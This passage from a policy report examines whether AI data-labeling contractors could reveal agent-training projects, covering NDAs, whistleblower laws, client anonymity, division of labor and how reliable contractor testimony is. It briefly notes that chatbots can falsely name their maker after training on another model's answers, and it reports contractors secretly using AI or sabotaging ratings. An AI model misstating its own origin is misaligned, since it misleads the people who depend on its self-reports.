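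The absence of such suits is weak evidence that vendors tolerate disclosure. TELUS Digital's American contractors must settle disputes through private arbitration, apart from requests for a temporary court order, and a claim in arbitration usually leaves no public record. A vendor also has little to gain from suing someone who earns $20 an hour, and a suit would draw attention to the project the vendor wanted to hide.

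### How many people stay silent?

The best figures come from Equidem, a labor rights organization that tried to interview data labelers and content moderators. Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee (2025), in *How NDAs Became the AI Industry’s Tool for Surveillance and Silence*, report that 75 of 105 workers in Colombia and 68 of 110 in Kenya declined. Organizers and union leaders in both countries blamed nondisclosure agreements for the refusals. One Colombian former labeler said people were too scared even to say the word "NDA". A Kenyan, Onyango, believed his agreement stopped him from talking about his work even to his family.

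It is hard to know how many refusals the agreements caused. Many people turn down interviews even when they have signed nothing, and Equidem had no comparison group. The explanation came from organizers rather than from the people who refused. Many workers also dealt with violent or sexual material, which they might not have wanted to discuss with a stranger anyway. Still, the agreements must account for some of the silence, because people like Onyango say so.

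According to the same figures, 72 people talked. AlgorithmWatch contacted more than 200 data workers on four continents and conducted over 50 in-depth interviews, many of them with Outlier contractors who had signed nondisclosure agreements. Dias reached Brazilian workers by joining the groups where they help each other with tasks, although their training materials were confidential. The disclosures about Stagecraft, Mercury and Lily also came from projects with confidentiality rules.

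Nondisclosure agreements could deter most people who would otherwise talk and still fail to keep a large project secret. Suppose, using invented rates, that one contractor in 100 would describe a project to a reporter without an agreement and one in 1,000 would with one. In a project with 3,000 contractors, about the size of Stagecraft, the chance that at least one person talks is still 95% with the agreement (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). With 250 contractors, about as many as Mercor needed for its APEX-Agents benchmark, the agreement reduces the chance from 92% to 22%. The calculation treats people's decisions as independent, which isn't quite right, because one source often introduces a reporter to others.

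A few hundred experts can write enough tasks to improve an agent, so the projects that matter most for a tools-only rule may be small enough for nondisclosure agreements to prevent leaks.

The agreements also affect what people disclose. Contractors complain openly about pay, and in some lawsuits they do so under their own names. Those who describe a client's instructions usually ask for anonymity and give few details, which makes their accounts harder to check. The Communications Workers of America argues that data workers should be able to organize without fear of violating restrictive agreements. Organizing would help with wages but add little to what outsiders know about agents.

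### Which laws protect a contractor who speaks?

A confidentiality agreement can't override every law. The table shows the protections most likely to apply to a contractor, as they stood in December 2026.

| Law | Does it cover independent contractors? | What they may report or discuss | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act, immunity clause | Yes | A suspected violation of law | Officials or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal | In force since 2016 |
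| US National Labor Relations Act | No | Pay and working conditions | Colleagues, unions and often the public | In force |
| California's SB 53 | No | A catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 | State or federal authorities, or certain people inside the company | In force since January 2026 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes | A violation of federal law involving AI, a serious danger left unaddressed, or a security lapse | Officials, Congress or a supervisor | Bill |
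| EU Whistleblower Directive, with the AI Act | Yes | A breach of the AI Act | The company or an authority; the public in limited cases | Covers AI Act reports since August 2026 |

#### Trade-secret law

The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets companies sue over stolen trade secrets in federal court. Its immunity clause, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), protects anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A company must mention the immunity in its confidentiality contracts, including those with contractors, or refer to a policy that does. If it doesn't, it can still sue under the Act, but it can't collect extra damages or legal fees from a worker it didn't notify.

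HumanSignal includes this notice and also lets contractors give documents to American government agencies without informing the company. TELUS Digital's contract does not include the notice, though one of the company's other policies may. Its contractors may disclose information if a court or agency orders them to, but they must first give the company ten days' written notice and a chance to object.

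The immunity covers claims under trade-secret law, but its text doesn't mention claims for breach of contract. It doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, and it doesn't stop a vendor from quietly giving the contractor no more tasks.

#### Labor law and the misclassification suits

The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees in the United States the right to discuss pay and conditions, whatever their contracts say. It excludes independent contractors, and vendors classify nearly all their data workers as contractors. The misclassification suits therefore matter for confidentiality as well as wages. Besides the three against Mercor, workers have sued Surge AI and Scale AI, and Scale was settling when Dzieza wrote in March 2026. In a December 2024 suit reported by AlgorithmWatch, Steve McKinney alleged that Scale had promised him $25 an hour and paid only part of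 it.

California law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can prove that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade in that kind of work. HumanSignal's terms have contractors agree to all three conditions, in almost the same words as the test. But courts look at how people actually work, and a vendor whose main product is training data would struggle to show that producing it is outside its usual business. TELUS Digital goes further and requires contractors to cover its costs, as far as the law allows, if a court decides that they were employees.

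If contractors won employee status in California, they would be covered by the state's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report violations of any law to the authorities. They wouldn't automatically count as employees under the federal act, which uses a different test. Even if they did, the act would mainly let them talk about their pay and hours, and a court could still treat a client's grading rules as a trade secret.

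Workers elsewhere may have even less protection. *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), a report by the German development agency GIZ, finds that many data workers in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa have no written terms and are not covered by national labor law.

#### Laws about AI

SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, prohibits their developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a catastrophic risk, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee who buys training data would probably not qualify, and a contractor at a vendor certainly wouldn't. SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have protected some contractors and unpaid advisers. SB 53 also defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,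 or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An agent learning to check invoices would not plausibly pose such a risk.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would help contractors much more. It explicitly covers independent contractors, and companies couldn't use a contract or arbitration clause to remove its protections. But the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

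The European Union protects a wide range of whistleblowers, including the self-employed and people who work for a company's suppliers. Under the Whistleblower Directive, a confidentiality agreement can't remove that protection, and someone who reasonably believes a report is true keeps it even if the report turns out to be wrong. Since August 2, 2026, this has applied to reports of AI Act breaches. But the Act doesn't forbid training agents. Its most relevant requirement is that developers of general-purpose models document the type and origin of their training data. Contractors rarely see that documentation, so they can't tell whether anything is missing from it.

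### What would a tools-only rule change?

All these laws except the labor act protect people who report a violation or a grave danger. Training an agent is lawful and usually not obviously dangerous. A contractor who told an official that a client was training an agent in a simulated bank would be reporting a normal business activity, and none of these laws would clearly protect the disclosure.

A tools-only rule could fill much of this gap without changing whistleblower law. If federal law banned training general agents, the same report would concern a suspected violation, so the trade-secret immunity would apply. In Europe, the result would depend on whether lawmakers put the rule in the AI Act or another law that the Directive covers. SB 53 would still exclude contractors.

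If the rule were a voluntary agreement among developers, breaking it wouldn't violate any law, so the immunity wouldn't protect a contractor who reported the breach. The same would be true of an international treaty that a country had signed but not yet written into its own law.

Contractors would also have to suspect a violation, because the American immunity applies to disclosures made to report or investigate a suspected one. Someone who has built a mailbox full of fictional emails may think of it as an odd creative writing job and not realize there is anything to report. Those who do become suspicious often won't be able to tell whether their work is for training or for evaluation, and a tools-only rule might still allow evaluation. They would need a law like the Directive, which protects people who make honest mistakes.

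Contracts like TELUS Digital's, which require ten days' notice, would create a different problem for an enforcer. If an agency ordered a contractor to hand over task instructions, the notice would warn the company, and perhaps its client, before the agency saw anything. A tools-only law could cancel such clauses. Congress has already limited the use of confidentiality agreements in sexual harassment cases through the Speak Out Act of 2022, which Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee cite as a first step.

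Even a well-written law would have trouble protecting contractors from losing work for speaking out. To prove retaliation, they normally have to show that the company dropped them because they spoke. Vendors drop people every week without saying why, so a contractor who reported a forbidden project and then received no more tasks would look just like thousands of others whose projects had ended.

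## Can workers tell who the client is?

A contractor who decided to report a project would often have trouble identifying the client. When Katya wrote ideal chatbot answers for Mercor, nobody told her whose chatbot they would train. Her managers spoke only of "the client", which is standard practice throughout the industry, according to Dzieza's 2026 feature.

### How vendors hide the client

Project names rarely reveal the client. *AI Is a Lot of Work* (Dzieza, 2023) describes annotators in Nairobi who worked on projects called Crab Generation and Pillbox Bratwurst. Often they didn't know the vendor either, so they couldn't look up its customers. Joe, who had trained hundreds of them, learned from Dzieza that Remotasks, the website they worked on, belonged to Scale AI. Neither company's website mentioned the other, and Scale said it used a separate name because its clients wanted confidentiality.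 Surge AI appeared to recruit through at least three plain websites under other names, though its chief executive would neither confirm nor deny this.

Even a contractor who knows the vendor can't narrow down the possible clients much. In 2023 Surge's customers included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic. Mercor serves OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as newer developers such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to 茄子. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reports that Mercor's head of product said in June 2025 that the company worked with six of the "Magnificent Seven", a group of very large American technology companies.

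The task itself may not reveal the client either. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person account of training AI, the writer grades conversations between a user and "the assistant". The instructions include a "bible" on how the assistant should respond, but the writer identifies the assistant only as one of the major chatbots.

Managers may not know much more than the people they manage. *I spent 18 months training generative AI* (The Spinoff, 2025) is a first-person account of producing questions and answers about images for an "anonymous client". Dana, the team leader, was frank with her team but often knew as little as they did, because each level of the company heard only what the level above chose to pass on. Someone in Dana's position can't accidentally reveal the client's name. If the vendor is itself a subcontractor, its senior staff may not know the name either.

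### Clues that give the client away

Workers can sometimes learn who the client is from the model itself. Anna, a contractor in Texas, joined a Slack channel of 1,500 people working on a project called Dolphin and spent her days talking to a chatbot. When she asked the chatbot what its purpose was, it gave her a link to Google DeepMind's website and replied that its creators had trained it to be helpful and safe. The chatbot was Sparrow, and a DeepMind researcher later discussed its annotators' pay with Dzieza, so Anna had identified the client correctly. Several other annotators identified their client by asking the chatbot for its company's terms of service.

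Clients can easily remove this clue by instructing their models not to name their maker, or by using software to blank out company names before contractors see the answers. People who use chatbots a lot might still recognize one by its style, but styles change with each new version, so style is weak evidence.

The wording of instructions can also identify a client. Victor, the annotator in Nairobi who labeled elbows and knees, had worked on another task whose instructions were nearly identical to OpenAI's. Dzieza concluded that Victor had probably been training ChatGPT. Most contractors couldn't make this comparison because it requires seeing both sets of instructions. The comparison is easier when a developer publishes its rules for how a model should behave, but a rival can then borrow the wording.

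A client's own platform is a much stronger clue. In late 2024, contractors were comparing answers from Google's Gemini with those of other models on an internal Google platform, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Techzine. They didn't have to infer the client from the answers because they were using its software. A developer that brings contractors onto its own system, or has its own staff review their work, loses much of the anonymity that the vendor provides.

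Data from a client's products can identify the client just as easily, especially if the data is private. In February 2026, workers at Sama reported seeing intimate footage recorded by Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses. Hardly anyone except Meta could have supplied many such recordings. Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the workers' accounts appeared, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026).

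Real users' data doesn't always identify the client, though. On her second Mercor project, Katya assessed chatbot conversations, and many of the users seemed to be Malaysians and Vietnamese practicing their English. Any large chatbot probably has users like that.

### Project Musen

Forbes (2025) interviewed five contractors who tagged Instagram videos for a Mercor project codenamed Musen. They reviewed video and audio from Reels, the short-video service on Facebook and Instagram, so that AI could learn to identify people and products. Mercor never officially named the client, but the contractors handled only content from Meta's apps and had been told that the client was Meta.

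This is also the closest thing to a documented case of a manager revealing the client's name by mistake, although it isn't clear who told the workers or whether it was an accident. Managers still seem to have said "the client" as usual. One contractor told Business Insider that "they kept stressing how happy the client was" shortly before the project ended. Meta declined to comment, and Mercor called the information inaccurate without saying which part.

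The videos alone would have been good evidence that Meta was the client, but not proof, because many Reels are public and another developer could have downloaded them to train a video model. Still, Meta had the most obvious reason to pay thousands of people to label only content from its own apps. Contractual bans on naming the client could do little to hide its identity, since everyone on the project saw the same kind of videos. After Mercor closed the Slack channel, some contractors regrouped on Reddit to work out what had happened.

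Knowing that the client was Meta would have been little help in enforcing a tools-only rule. A tool can identify products in videos, and the contractors' other tasks, such as ranking answers from different models, don't require an agent either. By contrast, some of Mercor's world-building contractors could tell that the work was for an agent but not who had ordered it.

This may be a common pattern. A client has no need to put its own products in a simulated office, so the clue that worked best on Musen is probably missing from the projects that matter most for a tools-only rule. Contractors on those projects would have to identify the client from the model, the platform or a careless manager.

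Some contractors never find out who the client is. Gizmodo describes gig workers on a platform called Figure Eight who labeled data for Project Maven, Google's work on drone AI for the Pentagon. When Google employees learned of the project, many objected, and the company backed away from Pentagon contracts that executives had hoped would be worth up to $346 million. The gig workers couldn't object because they didn't know what they were building. One former worker told The Intercept that Figure Eight didn't tell people whom their data would benefit. A worker who discovered that the client was Google would still have had to find out about the Pentagon's involvement.

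### How workers get it wrong

Ammon News' *Google is using Anthropic's Claude to improve its Gemini AI* reports that one of the answers contractors compared on Google's platform read "I am Claude, created by Anthropic". The contractors knew that they were working for Google and that the answer came from a rival's model. On a platform that didn't identify the client, the same sentence could easily have led them to think they were working for Anthropic. Google DeepMind confirmed that it compares models but denied training Gemini on Claude's answers, according to The Decoder's *Google pits its Gemini AI against Anthropic's Claude in internal benchmarking tests*.

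A contractor who sees several models over many tasks has a slightly better chance of identifying the client. If one model appears in every comparison while the others change, it probably belongs to the client. This doesn't work if the software hides which answer came from which model.

A model can also be wrong about who made it. Developers sometimes train a model on answers written by another company's model, and by 2023 some were using OpenAI's GPT-4 for this. If those answers include sentences like "I was created by OpenAI", the new model may learn to repeat them. A contractor who asked about its maker would then get a confident but false reply. Anna's evidence was stronger than a name alone because DeepMind later discussed the project, but few contractors get that kind of confirmation.

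Open models can also mislead contractors about the client, because anyone can download and run them. A contractor who recognized Alibaba's Qwen3.5 in Mercor's own training experiment might have wrongly concluded that the client was Alibaba. The same guess could be right about another Mercor project. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), ChinaTalk reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold software engineering environments to Alibaba.

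Some workers identify the vendor and mistake it for the client. One annotator was labeling the emotions of people calling Domino's to order pizza. After searching online, the annotator told Dzieza, "I am working for a 25-year-old billionaire," presumably meaning Alexandr Wang, Scale AI's founder. Scale was only the middleman, and the client might have been Domino's or a firm that sells telephone software to restaurants.

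A codename can mislead because it may belong to the vendor and cover work sold to several clients. "Management Consulting World No. 133", for example, sounds like an item in Mercor's own catalog. Two contractors on such a project could name different clients and both be right.

One client's work can also run under two names. When Musen ended, Mercor offered people places on a project called Nova. A contractor who worked on both told Business Insider that the tasks were the same. Someone who tracked only codenames on a forum would have counted two projects, although little had changed except the pay.

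### An American vendor may have a Chinese client

Mercor is based in San Francisco and most of its experts are American, so its contractors can usually make a good guess that the client is an American developer. That guess may become less reliable. *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* (The Information, November 2026) cites two people who said the company plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and wants more clients in the region, including Chinese developers.

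Mercor's chief executive has confirmed that the company works with Chinese clients and said they bring in less than 1% of its revenue, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Mercor's revenue reached a rate of about $2 billion a year in June 2026, so Chinese clients would account for less than $20 million a year. A Mercor contractor who knows nothing else about a project can therefore infer that the client is very unlikely to be Chinese.

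Mercor's figure doesn't apply to other vendors. Forbes reported that China's six largest AI developers together spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. It got this estimate from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. If this estimate and Mercor's figure are both roughly right, nearly all of the money goes to Mercor's competitors. ChinaTalk named nine American vendors in connection with Chinese developers' projects, including Surge AI, Turing and Invisible, but its evidence varied by company and didn't show that all nine had sold environments.

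A contractor also can't rule out a Chinese client just because the vendor works for the American government. In *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*, King (2026) names Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing as vendors that reportedly did business with Chinese developers, and reports that such vendors also supply leading American developers and the Pentagon. The subject of a task doesn't reliably identify the client either. A vendor could sell the same exercises in American tax law to an American developer and to one in Beijing that wants its model to do well on an English-language benchmark.

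### What a report is worth without a name

Suppose a contractor who knows the vendor but not the client reports that a model works through a simulated hospital for a hundred steps at a time, that the records reset after each attempt, and that pharmacists mark where it went wrong. Whoever the client is, the report shows that somebody is paying to train or test an agent for hospital work. It also indicates which professions and software are involved, and perhaps how many people have joined.

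An enforcer could then ask the vendor, which presumably knows who pays its invoices. The contractor's guess about the client might help investigators decide where to look first, but it should stay separate from what the contractor saw. Otherwise, one wrong inference from a model's name could send investigators to the wrong company and make the accurate parts of the report look unreliable.

Not knowing the client's name would matter more if a tools-only rule applied only to some developers. The hospital project would break an American rule if the client were an American developer, but it might fall outside the rule if the client were a Chinese developer, unless the rule also bound the vendor. The client might also be a hospital chain, or the vendor might be running its own experiment. The contractor could give the same description of the work in all of these cases.

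## How much does dividing the work hide?

The contractor in the hospital example could describe the whole project, from the software to the pharmacists who marked the model's mistakes. Few contractors see that much because of fragmentation, the division of a project so that each contractor sees only a small part. Dzieza writes that the annotators he met in 2023 couldn't have revealed much about their projects even if they had wanted to, and that a crucial reason was an "extreme division of labor." How much fragmentation hides depends on how the client or vendor divides the project, and agent training is harder to divide than most data work.

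### Who sees what

In the simulated accounting office, a model learns to find invoices that don't match their orders. A vendor that wanted to hide the office's purpose could have one group write the invoices and emails, another the requests, another the rubrics, and another review everything. The client would then train the model on its own computers, where none of these groups could watch.

The table shows what people in such a project would probably learn. Its entries are inferred from the projects that workers have described. A real vendor may combine several of these jobs.

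| Position | What this person sees | What they could conclude | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document writer | Invented invoices, emails and company history | Someone wants a realistic office | Whether a model will act in it |
| Task writer | The finished office, and often a model's attempts | A model is supposed to do office work alone | Whether the client trains on the task or only tests with it |
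| Rubric writer | The request, the files and the right result | What counts as success | Often, the steps the model takes |
| Reviewer | Many people's requests, files and rubrics | The range of tasks, and how the rules are changing | What the client does with the batch |
| Team lead | Headcount, deadlines, questions and new instructions | The project's size and timing | Often, the client's name |
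| Vendor's account staff | Orders, payments and the client's complaints | Who the client is and what its model does badly | What happens in the training run |

Reviewers see more than writers because they need the request and files to judge a rubric. They also see many people's work, so they notice when the client starts rejecting something it used to accept. Some reviewers used to be ordinary contractors. Anna, who talked to DeepMind's chatbot all day, saw colleagues become reviewers and Slack administrators, though she didn't know why.

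*Whose AI Dream?* (Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan, 2022) describes similar layers at annotation firms in India, where some people label data, others check quality and others manage teams. These firms also give clients dedicated communication channels, so a client's complaint probably reaches a manager first, and the annotators may receive only a new rule.

Even the account staff can't name the client for a ready-made task that nobody has bought yet.

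### Dividing by volume and by function

A vendor can divide a project by volume, giving many people the same whole task, or by function, giving each group a different step.

Dividing the work by volume, so that many people do the same task, hides little. Any of the 1,500 people in Anna's Slack channel could have asked the chatbot who had made it, as she did. Another thousand people would have finished the work sooner but hidden it no better, and any of them might have talked. The information a contractor on such a project lacks is mostly about its scale, such as how many other people are working on it and in which professions.

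Dividing work by function can hide its purpose from the workers. Dzieza's 2026 feature describes several steps in producing voice data. An aspiring screenwriter recorded himself asking a chatbot for a workout plan while rattling pots and pans in his kitchen. For another job, he gave financial advice by phone to a series of callers, who he guessed were also workers. Recordings like these may then go in pieces to someone like Ernest, who marked when each speaker started and stopped. The screenwriter knew that somebody wanted realistic speech, and Ernest could guess that his task had to do with timing. Neither could tell whether the result would be a voice for a chatbot or an agent that makes phone calls by itself.

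Vendors divide rubric work in the same way. According to the same feature, some people write rubrics, others grade the rubrics, others use them to grade a chatbot's answers, and others use them to write golden outputs. Mercor's job advert *Management Consulting Expert* offers $150 to $220 an hour to consultants who write grading criteria and score finished work but produce no deliverables themselves. They score work from both AI and people. A consultant might see a model's slide deck without the steps behind it, and then couldn't tell whether a chatbot had written it in one go or an agent had spent an hour searching through files.

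### Why expert tasks resist fine division

Work becomes difficult to divide in tasks like this one from Mercor's APEX-Agents benchmark, which anyone can read on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. The agent has to revise a valuation of the consumer-goods company Kenvue by replacing the long-term growth rate with the rise in consumer prices over most of 2025, adding 0.6 percentage points to the discount rate, and setting sales growth to 0.5% a year. The rubric's only criterion is that the answer gives an implied share price of $12.75.

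Someone who saw only this criterion could check an answer in seconds and would learn nothing about agents. But the person who wrote it knows what the agent's job is, because they had to do that job themselves by opening the valuation model, looking up the price data, making the changes and reading off the result.

So a vendor can easily divide the work of checking answers, but not the work of writing the criteria. It can even use a model instead of people to check answers. When Vidgen and colleagues compared their judge model with human experts on 747 judgments, the two agreed 98.5% of the time. If a developer relies on such a judge, fewer people see the work, but someone who understands the whole task still has to write the criteria.

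In another task in the benchmark, the request and the rubric don't match. The request is for a yes-or-no answer on whether a buyer is right that a car company must still fulfill its contract after a riot closed its factories. The golden output and the rubric instead address whether the contract's wording needs an update. An agent that answered the actual question would almost certainly fail. Perhaps someone rewrote the request and forgot to change the other two. A vendor that assigned requests and rubrics to groups that couldn't talk to each other would probably have to catch many more errors like this.

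Mercor didn't divide the expert work on this benchmark very finely. The 256 experts both contributed and reviewed, and their work ranged from inventing scenarios to checking rubrics. The task names seem to include the writers' initials, and at least ten different sets of initials appear on tasks set in the Kenvue world. This suggests that Mercor divided the work by volume, with each person writing complete tasks. But Mercor intended to publish the benchmark, so it had little reason to keep information from its experts. On the world-building projects that workers described to Dzieza, Mercor did divide the work by function, with separate teams for documents and tasks.

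Taking away context can damage even simple data. Google once had workers in India label the emotions in Reddit posts without seeing the context of each post. Surge AI later had people familiar with American internet culture relabel the posts, and they found 30% of the original labels wrong. For example, the first workers had marked "hell yeah my brother" as annoyance. Surge sells more careful labeling, so it benefits from this comparison. Unfamiliar slang may also explain more of the errors than missing context does.

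### What people doing small tasks understand

Many labeling jobs are much easier to divide. Joe's trainees in Nairobi understood why someone would want them to mark cyclists in street scenes, but not why they had to decide whether a robot or a human had spoken a snippet of distorted dialogue. Another project had people upload photos of themselves with a blank expression, then with a grin, then in a motorcycle helmet.

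Long instructions don't necessarily help annotators work out what a task is for. When Dzieza signed up to label clothes in photographs, the rules came to 43 printed pages. He had to label leggings but not tights, and costumes but not armor. Although the rules were extremely precise, they were of little use for working out why anyone wanted the clothes labeled.

An annotator whom Dzieza calls Lewis said, "We only know as much as we need to know to get work done". That is very little for a clothing labeler, but someone who writes an agent's tasks needs to know most of what the agent is supposed to do.

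There is little research on this question. Wang and colleagues interviewed 25 annotators, 10 industry managers and 12 engineers between December 2020 and July 2021. Most of the annotators labeled images or video for the car industry, and they often saw the job as a way into advanced AI work such as self-driving cars. They apparently knew roughly what their labels were for, but the purpose is unusually easy to guess when the images show street scenes.

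Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Problems with Proxies*, interviewed 52 people who order data work through platforms such as Mechanical Turk. They argue that annotators know a dataset more intimately than anyone else and could report, for example, that it underrepresents some group of people. But the people who order the work have discouraged workers from sharing what they notice, and information tends to flow one way. Knowing a dataset is also different from knowing a project's purpose. An annotator could be certain that a set of photographs contains too few older women without knowing whether it will train software for a camera or for a border checkpoint. The interviews were with people who order the work, so they can't establish how much the workers understood. Neither study tested whether annotators could identify a project's purpose from their part of it.

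### Project Maven

The clearest modern example of divided work hiding its purpose is the image labeling that gig workers did for Project Maven, Google's drone project for the Pentagon. In October 2017, Google sent raw aerial images and labeling instructions to a gig-work platform later renamed Figure Eight, according to emails obtained by The Intercept (2019). The workers labeled parts of each image so that software could learn to distinguish buildings, trees and other objects. The Pentagon wanted its analysts to be able to click on a building and see the people and vehicles associated with it.

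Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, said the workers didn't know they were working for Google or the military. He added that the company did similar labeling for driverless cars, so anyone who wondered about the task had an innocent explanation. A former worker said the platform usually gave a reason for a task, such as helping machines recognize a certain product. Such a reason can be true without revealing who will use the result.

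The evidence that the workers were unaware is good but indirect. It comes mainly from Pleskow, and the workers quoted by The Intercept described the platform's usual practice rather than their own work on Maven. Some labelers may have suspected surveillance when they looked at aerial pictures of a city.

AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt* reports that concern spread inside Google after engineer Liz Fong-Jones drew attention to Maven in an internal blog post. Unlike the gig workers, Google's employees could find out both what the software did and who wanted it.

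Maven is a poor guide to how well a developer could hide agent training. A labeled building looks the same whether the label will be used for a map or a drone, but a task in which a model has to find an order, issue a refund and write to the customer describes the behavior the client wants. Maven is more useful for judging how well a developer could hide an agent's purpose, since the same tasks about scheduling trucks and ordering spare parts could help train an agent for a supermarket or an army.

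### Oak Ridge

The American government kept a much larger workforce uninformed during the Second World War. At the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, young women, many of them just out of high school, sat at control panels and turned knobs to keep needles within set ranges. The machines separated the uranium needed for a bomb from the more common kind. Supervisors taught the women how to respond to the readings but not what the machines produced. Most of the operators found out only after the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945.

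Dividing a project by function can keep a very large number of people from learning its purpose for years, as it did at Oak Ridge, where tens of thousands worked. But it didn't keep out spies. George Koval, a Soviet agent in the US Army, worked there as a radiation safety officer, a job that took him around much of the site. He had to see many people's work to do his job, as a reviewer at a data vendor does.

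The comparison with agent training fails mainly because an operator at Oak Ridge could do her job perfectly without knowing anything about uranium, while a lawyer has to know what a legal agent does to write a good task for it. The government could also keep its purpose secret more easily than a data vendor can. Oak Ridge was a guarded town in wartime, and the public had never heard of an atomic bomb. Today's contractors work from home, often for several vendors, and can read about AI agents in the news.

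### How the fragments fit together again

Contractors already share what they know. Victor, the annotator in Nairobi, told people about good tasks in WhatsApp groups and held video calls to show them how to do the work. Sharing helps most when people have different pieces of a project. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes an exchange from Dzieza's feature in which a worker asked on Slack how long the tasks would last. A colleague wondered the same thing, and whether there would be time to sleep, but nobody answered. But if someone who wrote the invoices for the accounting office met someone who wrote its tasks, they could reconstruct most of the project.

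To do that, they first have to realize they worked on the same thing. Labels such as "Management Consulting World No. 133" make this easier. The task names in Mercor's public benchmark also include world numbers, such as 128 and 131 for consulting, 246 for banking and 416 for law, so World 133 probably belongs to the same series. A contractor who remembered working on World 131 could download the benchmark, find the files about a European power company called EuroGrid, and learn that Mercor had turned them into test questions.

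That wouldn't rule out other uses. One writer's published tasks for World 131 are numbered 5 and 12. If writers number their own tasks in order, that person wrote at least ten others, most of which Mercor seems to have rejected, held back or used elsewhere.

#### Estimating the number of worlds

Numbered labels can also help an outsider estimate the size of a project. Allied statisticians used the serial numbers on German tanks to estimate how many were being built. For June 1940 to September 1942, their estimate was 246 tanks a month, while the estimate from conventional intelligence was about 1,400. German records later showed 245.

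If *m* is the highest number seen and *k* is how many different numbers people have seen, the estimated total is

m(1 + 1/k) − 1

Randomly seen numbers should be spread fairly evenly, so the gap between the highest one and the true total should be about as large as the average gap below it. A single sighting of 133 gives an estimate of 133 × 2 − 1 = 265 worlds. Four different sightings with 133 as the highest give 133 × 1.25 − 1, or about 165. The 95% confidence interval starts at 133 in both cases, but its upper end falls from about 2,660 with one sighting to about 280 with four.

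*Introducing the APEX-agents benchmark* (Foody, Nitski and Vidgen, 2025) also mentions a "Consulting World 102", which, with 128, 131 and 133, makes four such sightings. But the formula assumes that the numbers start at 1 and have no gaps, and that people are equally likely to see any of them. The four sightings fit these assumptions badly, because if there were 165 consulting worlds numbered from 1, four random sightings would all be above 101 only about 2% of the time.

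The numbers for banking and law suggest that the first digit stands for the profession. World 133 would then be the 33rd consulting world. Mercor might instead number the worlds of all professions in one series, perhaps in blocks.

| How Mercor might number its worlds | Numbers used | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting worlds start at 1 (one sighting) | 133 | 265 consulting worlds |
| Consulting worlds start at 1 (four sightings) | 102, 128, 131, 133 | 165 consulting worlds |
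| The first digit stands for the profession | 2, 28, 31, 33 | 40 consulting worlds |
| All professions share one series | 102, 128, 131, 133, 246, 416 | 484 worlds in all |

Forty is the most plausible estimate for consulting, though the sightings still aren't random. Mercor chose which worlds to mention or publish, and it may have picked ones it finished at about the same time. Even 40 is well above the 11 consulting worlds in the benchmark.

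The estimated workforce depends heavily on which reading is right. Mercor used about eight experts per world for its benchmark. At that rate, 40 worlds would need roughly 300 consultants and 265 worlds would need about 2,000. The workers Dzieza interviewed had already guessed that the project involved hundreds or thousands of people, and the formula alone can't narrow that range. An outsider also needs to know how the vendor numbers its worlds, which a team lead could probably explain easily.

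A vendor could easily prevent this kind of counting by starting at an arbitrary number, skipping some numbers or using a separate series for each client. Mercor already gives every world a long random code as well as a number, and nobody can estimate a total from random codes. The codes would be awkward to use in conversation, but that is a minor inconvenience for a vendor that wants secrecy.

The clues inside the files are much harder to remove. EuroGrid's name appears in requests and criteria by several writers. A vendor could use one name for the company in the documents and another in the tasks, so that the two groups wouldn't recognize each other's work, but then the agent would be looking for a company that isn't in its files. The vendor would have to make the names match again before delivery, and whoever did that would see both halves of the project.

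## How much weight can this testimony bear?

Someone who has seen both halves of a project can still describe it wrongly, and an outsider usually can't check the description against the files. Most accounts mix what contractors saw with what they inferred or heard. For example, a contractor might see that the mailbox was back to normal every morning and conclude that "they're building a robot accountant." That conclusion may be false even if the contractor is honest and right about the mailbox.

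### How accounts go wrong

The Stagecraft contractor who said everybody knew they were training AI to replace them may have been presenting a guess as knowledge, as people often do.

Shared chat channels make guesses look better supported than they are. In a Slack channel with 1,500 members, one person's theory can become accepted as fact within a week, and a reporter who then interviews ten members could hear it from all ten. Cox describes contractors on OpenAI projects who post a piece of work on Slack and ask, "Is this AI?" According to one of them, the answer is usually yes. But nobody in the channel has a dependable test, and the reviewers' instructions forbid AI detection tools because they are unreliable. A contractor who later tells a friend that a colleague's work "was AI" is repeating the channel's majority opinion.

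Some contractors don't pay much attention to the work. One told Cox that vendors had caught "tons" of people using AI in a group of thousands. Another admitted to using it for "a little boost". Someone who pastes the instructions into a chatbot and the chatbot's answer into the form may remember little of either. Another contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies, sometimes ignored the answers and chose at random, or picked the worst one to sabotage the training. That person could probably describe the screen and the pay accurately but would be a poor source on whether the client's model had improved.

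Inattention matters less for people who write tasks than for people who rate answers. A rater can choose between two answers without reading either, but it is much harder to write a task that the model fails and a reviewer accepts without understanding the task, unless a chatbot writes it.

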